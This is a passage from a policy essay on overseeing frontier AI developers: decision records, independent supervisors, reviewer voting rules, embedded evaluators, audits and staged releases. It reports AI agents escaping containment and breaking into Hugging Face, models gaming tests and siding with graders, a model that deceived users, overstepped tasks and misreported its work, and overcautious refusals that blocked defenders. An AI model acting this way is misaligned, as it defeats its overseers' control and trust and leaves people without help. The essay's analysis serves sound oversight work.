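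In addition to the named owner, each decision has a written record, which staff fill in before the company acts and update later with the outcome. It lists who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the step. The person who objects must not depend on the project for pay or promotion. The public summary names anyone who overrides a warning.

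The record also has to cover choices made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its leaders might have learned about the agents' message board if someone had been required to sign for the restart and list earlier warnings on a form. Another team had already noticed the message board, so the form would have helped only if the signer had asked other teams what they had seen.

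Personal responsibility can make people too cautious as well as more careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite surgeons who keep their death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. The researchers propose reviewing whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. People could then defend a careful decision that turned out badly, but a manager who ignored a warning without giving a written reason would have no defence. They would extend this accountability to AI agents by giving each one a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date.

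### A supervisor from outside

Their other main measure is an independent team inside each laboratory. The team would have the employee-level access that several companies have promised to embedded evaluators but, unlike them, would also have separate funding and the authority to halt certain actions. Laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that none pays its own supervisor directly. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the final power to halt an action would not report to the chief executive.

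The model is bank supervision, in which officials use mild powers constantly and drastic ones rarely. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a supervisor might never use the drastic powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used the strongest of its broad powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### The proposal against its own warnings

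The proposal lists ways its measures could fail, some of which apply to the proposal itself. One warning is that if a record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". Yet for now the proposal asks laboratories only to publish, each on its own. There would be no supervisor to read the full record, and each laboratory would write its own summary. Any consequences would have to come from customers, insurers and investors. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that if those groups do nothing, the first laboratory to publish takes on the burden and gets nothing in return. A laboratory could also meet the fourth requirement every year by truthfully admitting that it had still not tested its stop. A deadline for the first test would prevent this.

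Another warning is that a laboratory may write the list of actions a supervisor can stop so that it never applies. The suggested list has three entries: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and allowing agents to work outside a sandbox. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in to justify the third entry, but those agents escaped without OpenAI's permission. On a literal reading, the list would not have let a supervisor stop the July restart, which was the best opportunity to prevent the break-in. The list also needs to cover resuming work after a containment failure.

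Independence creates other problems. The draft terms for the independent body bar any contributor from supplying more than 20% of its money, so it needs at least five contributors, and one willing laboratory could not start it alone. The terms specify who can remove a member but not who chooses the first members. The supervisors would also rely on the laboratory for access, and many would have worked for a laboratory or hope to work for one. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and would limit it with fixed terms and waiting periods between jobs.

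Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could gain if companies adopt it. Their appendix of fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman veto to the factory cord that any worker may pull, shows that the ideas are familiar, but they acknowledge that it is not evidence the ideas would work for AI. The written record is the most promising part, because a company can start one cheaply and learn from it even if nobody else joins. The supervisor needs more design work before anyone could judge it.

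### Three boards that failed

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. It had eight members, would meet four times that year and could only advise. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met. There is a good case for a council with a wide range of political views, although such a council was always likely to upset someone. But Google chose the members itself and then announced them, so staff could object only by attacking the people chosen. Agreeing on a selection method first would have given the council some protection. Having real work to defend would also have helped, but the council had only an advisory role and had not yet done any work.

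Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board with a better record. In 2019 the company followed its advice to keep facial recognition off body cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. This plan was broader than the police trial, and the board had not reviewed it. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board's advice had worked while Axon was willing to listen, but when it wasn't, the members' only remaining power was to resign publicly.

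OpenAI's board had the formal power that the Google and Axon bodies lacked. On 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

The board's decision may not have been a safety veto, though people often describe it as a failed one. Gioino reports that safety concerns played a part. But according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale blamed a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. The inquiry also found that the board had acted within its authority, but in haste and without a full investigation or any warning to key stakeholders. Whatever their motive, the directors could not sustain the decision, because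 it depended on hundreds of people who could quit and the board had given them little reason to stay. The directors also used their most drastic power, when a two-week hold on a single model, with written reasons, would have required much less of the staff.

### Can a guardian be too strong?

In a paper that Gioino describes, Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard, draw on the OpenAI case to argue that people with the power to override investors for the sake of a mission can end up damaging that mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social aims. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts followed, and seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever then gave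 the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent, and later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried therefore prefers Anthropic's arrangement, in which a supermajority of investors can end the Trust. Trustees who know this should push for moderate changes and so stay in place to push again. But the Trust exists for the occasions when restraint is expensive, which is also when investors are most likely to end it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University makes a similar point in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), where she expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Fried agrees that Anthropic's structure is untested.

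Three companies are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and we can learn little about a dangerous model from a dispute over ice cream sales. Still, the cases suggest giving guardians smaller powers, such as ordering short delays or more tests, along with the drastic ones. Outside backing may also help. OpenAI's 2023 board had none, whereas the committee's powers now rest on agreements with two attorneys general. Fried thinks OpenAI may eventually ask Delaware and California to change the terms if those terms get in the way of selling shares to the public.

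### A review that controlled the money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has less dramatic powers and a better record. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants wrote a short statement of the harms their research might do to society and how they would reduce them. A faculty panel from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes. Researchers received no money until they completed the process.

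The panel reviewed 41 proposals, including 35 for small starter grants. It sent 10 of those 35 back for further discussion, and every project eventually went ahead. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who replied felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Few people answered, so the true share who felt influenced could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The survey recorded only the researchers' own impressions, and nobody measured whether the projects did less harm.

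The review influenced researchers because it came while plans were still easy to change and because their grants depended on it. A frontier developer could copy this by withholding computing time for a training run until reviewers have finished. The Stanford reviewers never wanted to refuse a project outright, so the results don't show what happens when reviewers do. An academic with a starter grant also has much less to lose from a redesign than a company with a finished model and a rival about to launch.

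### How many objections should stop a model

A board that can refuse needs a voting rule, and the choice of rule matters a lot. In a hypothetical example, five reviewers examine a model independently. Each has a 0.6 probability of catching a serious flaw if the model has one, and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm if the model is sound.

Suppose first that one objection is enough to stop the release. A flawed model then gets through only if all five reviewers miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 0.01. The panel therefore catches 99% of flawed models. It also stops 41% of sound models, because the probability that all five reviewers approve a sound model is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59.

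Under majority rule, at least three reviewers must object. For a flawed model, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five objections are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. These add up to 0.683, so the panel catches 68% of flawed models. The same sum for a sound model is just under 1%.

A rule that requires two objections falls between these, catching 91% of flawed models and stopping 8% of sound ones. The best choice depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10 in every 100 models are flawed, requiring two objections instead of three catches 2.3 more flawed models and stops 6.6 more sound ones. That is worth doing if releasing a flawed model is more than about three times as bad as stopping a sound one. Requiring only one objection catches just 0.8 more flawed models than requiring two and stops 29.5 more sound ones, so a flawed release would have to be about 38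 times as bad. It may well be that bad if the model could help someone start an epidemic, but not if the model sometimes gives bad tax advice.

A company can reduce the trade-off by keeping the first hold brief. Suppose one objection triggers a brief hold, and a second panel of five, equally skilled and independent of the first, extends it if at least two members object. Together, the two panels would extend the hold for 90% of flawed models and only 3% of sound ones, although the first panel would still briefly hold 41% of sound models.

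These figures hold only if reviewers behave the same way under every rule, which is doubtful. A reviewer who alone can stop a product worth billions will feel pressure to approve it. If that pressure halved both probabilities, to 0.3 and 0.05, the single veto would catch 83% of flawed models and stop 23% of sound ones.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Reviewers who trained in the same field, work for the same manager and read the same test results tend to miss the same flaws. In the extreme case they always agree, and five reviewers are no better than one. The middle column of this table assumes that they judge as a single reviewer would half of the time and independently the rest.

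| Objections needed | Independent reviewers | Alike half of the time | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% of flawed models stopped, 41% of sound | 79% and 25% | 60% and 10% |
| Two | 91% and 8% | 76% and 9% | 60% and 10% |
| Three | 68% and 1% | 64% and 5% | 60% and 10% |

When reviewers think alike, changing the voting rule achieves little, and adding more people of the same kind achieves nothing. A company would do better to choose reviewers from different fields, have different bodies appoint them, and ask each to write down a verdict before hearing the others. The reviewers also need separate sources of evidence. If five reviewers had all relied on the monitor that failed Anthropic's test on the Mythos 5 incident, all five would have missed the incident.

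## Testing a model before the decision

Much of the evidence reviewers use to judge a model comes from red teams, people who attack or probe a system to find its failures before others do. Even a skilled red team will find little if the developer gives it two days with a finished product. The rules of the test therefore matter as much as the testers' methods. Those rules determine who tests the model, what the testers may see, how long they have, who pays them, what they may publish, and what the developer must do about a bad result.

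### What testers agree to

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways outsiders assess the company's models. Some teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model. Others review the company's tests instead of running new ones, which makes sense when an experiment needs computing power that few outsiders have. Specialists also try realistic tasks from their own field and judge how much the model would help a novice. For GPT-5, biologists and other experts used a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The ordinary version might have just refused, and they would have learned little about what the model can do.

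OpenAI offers to pay every tester regardless of the result, though some decline payment. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released require testers to get written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. OpenAI says it checks drafts for secrets and factual errors. Those are fair reasons for a review, since a report on biological weapons can itself be dangerous, but they don't require a general right of approval. A narrower clause would let the company remove only listed kinds of information and let testers tell readers that it had done so.

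The duty to act on a bad result is the least developed part of these arrangements. The excerpts cover publication and confidentiality, but none requires OpenAI to delay a release or repeat a test. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, outside reviewers recommended changes to the company's tests of how much harm a malicious user could do by retraining the model. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. A contract could make such responses mandatory. It could require a named manager to answer each serious finding in writing before release, and require the people who found a flaw to test the fix.

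### From invited guests to reviewers of the company

OpenAI began giving outside groups early versions of its models to test with GPT-4, released in March 2023. The company chose the testers and decided what they saw. Governments then set up their own testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI works with both. A developer can't cut off a public institute's funding, although it may still control how early the institute sees a model.

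Independent evaluators gradually moved from testing models to checking companies' arguments about them. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two organizations had discussed.

Many outside tests still covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't see by questioning the model. And a model may detect that it is being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are an example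 of the first problem, since OpenAI never intended to release the models behind them.

In July 2026 Apollo Research, which specialises in studying models that covertly work against their developers, proposed that outsiders assess the training run as well. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of news in the field, evaluators would need access to test versions of the model saved during training, examine the training data and records, and review how staff responded to warning signs. Apollo had already tested saved versions from a run of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Testing only the late version would have shown the behaviour but not that training had been strengthening it.

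The review of staff decisions addresses the less obvious risk that repeated corrections will hide a problem. If engineers notice that a model's written reasoning looks dishonest, they may reasonably train it on better examples. But if they do this many times, they may teach the model to write reasoning that looks honest whether or not it is. An outsider who sees only the final model cannot tell how its reasoning came to look honest.

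### How much an audit can promise

An audit can involve anything from reading a company's documents to searching its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which matches the best practice of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 require methods that do not exist yet, and at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

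If a developer claims to monitor all its internal agents, a level 1 auditor might check the company's description of its monitoring. At level 2, the auditor might interview engineers and compare the description with internal records. Only at level 4 could the auditor rule out that the company was secretly running a large group of agents. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

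They also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold, because a company can change a model days after the audit. To protect auditors' independence, they propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

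The first pilot to follow came in August 2026, when the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's weights. When an evaluator sends its questions to a company's model, the company can see them and could train on them. The company could avoid this by giving the evaluator the weights, but developers almost never do.

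The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the operator cannot read. Both sides first approved the software, and the hardware then confirmed that the enclave was running it. The questions and model weights went in encrypted, and only the institute could decrypt and grade the model's answers. Google could keep parts of its code hidden as long as those parts used only approved functions with no network access.

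The design had gaps in practice. The institute knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would not be inspected, and Google's own services signed the confirmation from the hardware. The model was a small one that Google had put into general use a year earlier, so no release decision depended on the result, and the partners published no score. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, while the legal agreements and code review were the expensive part. As *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes it, the pilot shows that a developer's fear of leaks need not rule out an independent test. Testing a model inside an enclave cannot answer questions about training or staff conduct.

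### Testers without a contract

Many useful testers have no agreement with the developer. A researcher who tries to make a public model produce dangerous material may be breaking its terms of use, and risks losing their account or being sued. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, rules that protect people from such penalties if they test in good faith and follow established practice. Both lawmakers and developers could create them.

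The conditions for protecting testers are hard to write. Honest researchers can't tell what a vague promise to protect "good faith" covers, and criminals can use a loose promise as an excuse. Total immunity would also leave anyone harmed by a careless tester with nobody to sue. A workable rule might protect testers who stay out of other people's accounts, stop once they have shown the flaw and report it privately first. OpenAI has opened a public channel for reporting safety failures, according to SecurityBrief UK, but it protects researchers only if its terms rule out retaliation.

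### The September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

The two companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks say that both companies sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

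Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no money, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace, so the estimate was close to it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the confidential version was more hesitant and called a figure above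 two plausible. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

Without METR, outsiders would have seen only the more confident version. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

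OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. Apollo Research and Transluce give the terms of their work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

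| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good |
| What the company can hold back | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and staff remarks it will not confirm | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
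| What evaluators can tell readers | That redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit the conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but reaches the same conclusion. He notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a White House accord and does not mention the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

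Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, so the public will know less about them than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But this restriction is less damaging than it looks, because the committee will receive Transluce's full findings and can block a release.

### Looking without stopping

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw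 from an audit.

Nobody yet knows what rule a person with the power to stop a project should apply. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has come too early, and wants the evidence made public so that standards can develop. Someone who halted a project today would be relying on private judgement. Outside evaluators can supply evidence now, and someone else can hold the power to stop a project. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for a government agency able to block or withdraw models after mandatory testing.

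The reply is persuasive about why evidence should come first, but it works only if people outside the company can see the evidence. Most of what METR found most useful at Anthropic stayed private. Until an agency of that kind exists, a developer that disagrees with its evaluators can also proceed anyway. As of late 2026, evaluators have no power to stop a developer, and their power to publish, which could partly substitute for it, is limited.

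### Two clocks

Even a good test loses much of its value if the developer has moved on before it ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each generation of model. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review specified in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

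Review debt builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the serious open questions about the last one. Comparing the time needed to build a generation with the time needed to check it gives an early sign of this debt. In a hypothetical case, a developer takes four months to build each generation and starts on the next one immediately, while the one outside team checking them takes six months for each.

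| Generation | Ready | Check begins | Check ends | Months from ready to checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 |
| 2 | Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 16 | 8 |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 22 | 10 |
| 4 | Month 16 | Month 22 | Month 28 | 12 |

The delay grows by two months with each generation. After two years the developer has built six generations and the team has checked three.

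Hiring a second team would stop the queue from growing, because each check could begin as soon as a model was ready. But the first check would still end in month 10. By then the second generation would have been ready for two months, and the third would be halfway through training. If the first team found that the training method taught models to hide their mistakes, the developer would already have used that method again.

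A strict rule would forbid the next training run until the check was complete. Each generation would then take ten months instead of four, so the developer would build three in two years instead of six. Few companies would accept that delay unless others did too, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would make such consequences binding only through a contract among several developers. The check could also begin during training, as Apollo's proposal would allow. With two teams, and two months of the work done before the model was ready, the first check would end in month 8, before the second generation was released and the third began training.

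A developer can easily manipulate the numbers by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it finishes quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks and the raw records behind them. They also warn against treating the ratio as a measure of safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The more useful part of the proposal is the rule published with the clocks, which states in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step.

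### Where tests go wrong

Testing schedules are often tight, although few developers publish how long testers had. Apollo wrote in July 2026 that alignment work during model development was "already very rushed and resource-constrained". Apollo gave no figures and had an interest in promoting outside assessments, but METR also had little time when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer, with three investigators spending six days at OpenAI. They reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour. Transluce's review at OpenAI will last six weeks. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after its first warning about the model, so a review of that length that began with the warning would have finished after the release.

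The way a test is funded can also weaken it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). With that much at stake, Accenture has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Brundage has suggested letting companies pay auditors but not choose them.

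An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer for access. METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, is unusually frank about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR needs good relations with companies and that this affected its choices. METR let participants withdraw without publicity, contested redactions only when it had strong grounds, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. These choices are understandable, but together they made the published report gentler than one from an inspector with a legal right of entry.

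A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary work, so a good score can be misleading. Better funding, longer schedules and more tests of the same kind won't solve this problem. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has taught them to do well on the tests. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test, as when Claude models attacked real companies after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying records of ordinary work alongside test results, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine models' behaviour during internal use. A review board could ask for the same records before it votes, and fail a model that behaves well only in tests.

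## Choosing whether and how widely to release

After testing a model, a developer can keep it for its own staff, offer it to selected organisations, admit groups of users one after another, sell access to anyone, or publish the weights. Each wider release lets more people benefit from the model but makes the developer's mistakes harder to correct.

### What a developer can still undo

A company that uses a model only internally can restrict it or shut it down at any time, but it cannot undo what the model has already done, such as writing flawed code or breaking into another firm's systems. Much of the harm from delaying release falls on outsiders who could have used the model. The company gives up sales but still gets the model's work, so it can wait more easily than they can.

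When a company releases a model only to vetted users, it knows who has access and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But someone who has used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software will still know about the flaw after losing access. Waiting for a wider release also hurts people left off the list, who may include defenders who need help urgently. When Hugging Face was responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents, it tried to use Anthropic's models, which refused to help. It turned to a Chinese open-source model instead, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. Those refusals came from overcautious safeguards, but a defender without access to a restricted model would be equally unable to get its help.

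In a staged release, the company can stop between stages, before most people depend on the model, but later groups have to wait. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. It promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Many subscribers found only a waiting screen. Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" but gave them no firm date, according to a newsletter item, ZURB's *openai shipped gpt 6 astra then locked out paying users*.

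Once anyone can buy access, the company can still tighten its filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model. But it may hesitate to withdraw the model, because that would hurt businesses that have built products on it. Customers no longer have to wait for the model, but a hasty release may harm people through misuse or the model's own mistakes.

A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, but it can attach conditions to them, as the Chinese company Z.ai did in August 2026. An investor's blog post, *the great segmentation*, describes how Z.ai released a smaller model under a permissive licence and then required a review for its flagship, tied to the revenue of companies that host it. Such terms may influence a large cloud company, but they will not stop a criminal who runs the model on a few rented computers. Delaying the release of weights harms researchers, small firms and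 anyone who needs a model that no supplier can switch off. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the main arguments for open weights are that they can spread innovation, strengthen defenders against hackers and keep a few companies from monopolising AI.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, tiny by today's standards. When OpenAI announced it on 14 February, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. But headlines had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and many people still remember it that way. Kobie (2026), for example, writes in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over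 safety worries* that OpenAI "famously didn't release" one of its models in 2019.

Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with researchers at several universities. One group showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. When it released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

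That result is hard to interpret. The danger may have been exaggerated from the start, or GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be much use to propagandists. The delay also had less effect than OpenAI intended. In August, six months into OpenAI's restriction, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. The clearest benefit of the delay was the research that outsiders did in the meantime, which was possible only because OpenAI had given them something to study.

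### Open weights, delayed or filtered

OpenAI faced the same choice in the summer of 2025 with a much more capable model. It first planned to publish the weights early in the summer, moved the release to mid-July, and then postponed it indefinitely. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

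OpenAI ended the indefinite delay after less than four weeks and published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025. Its staff had first retrained the model, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the High level in OpenAI's safety framework. This was the right kind of test for open weights, because a model's refusals matter little if anyone who downloads it can train them away. The developer therefore has to assess what a skilled, hostile user could do with the model.

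A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Someone who downloads the model cannot unlock knowledge that it never acquired, and would have to teach the model that knowledge.

Such a filter may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and that its new one would score 90% without the filter and 80% with it. The filter then removes only a sixth of the 60-point improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability is probably ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. The developer in this example shows restraint by giving up something customers might have paid for, but anyone could still download a model far better at hacking than the previous one.

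### Hacking skills for selected defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back models that are good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Apple. MacRumors (2026) explains that a model that can find serious flaws can also exploit them. Giving defenders the model first gives them time to find and repair their own flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

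Anthropic later used Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted companies, to control access to the stronger Mythos 5, so the limited preview became a lasting arrangement. In November 2026 Anthropic announced two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic thus moved from restricting a whole model to restricting particular abilities, so most customers don't have to wait.

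OpenAI did something similar with Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026 it said that a small group of testers would get access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and that it would later widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers include the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure. Forlini reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

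OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses. The safeguards on the general version can also interrupt work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but OpenAI warned that businesses that connect their own software to the model will see the task stop.

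A head start helps defenders only if they use it. A hospital that takes a year to install a software update gains nothing from a two-month lead, and the lead ends as soon as attackers get a comparable model from someone else. A developer that restricts access to give defenders a lead should therefore report how many flaws the selected organisations have found and how many the software's owners have fixed. It could then use those figures to decide when to widen access. OpenAI says it must first be confident that the model has "the right calibration", which nobody outside the company can check.

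### The version OpenAI dropped

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. On 28 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions, and reportedly failed to tell people about things it had or had not done.

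Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when the work gets difficult. An agent is of little use if it stops at every obstacle, but if it never stops, it may bypass an access restriction to reach the user's file. Deception makes such overreach much worse, because a user who gets a false account of the work has no reason to look for damage.

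Outside experts welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating it at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the problem.

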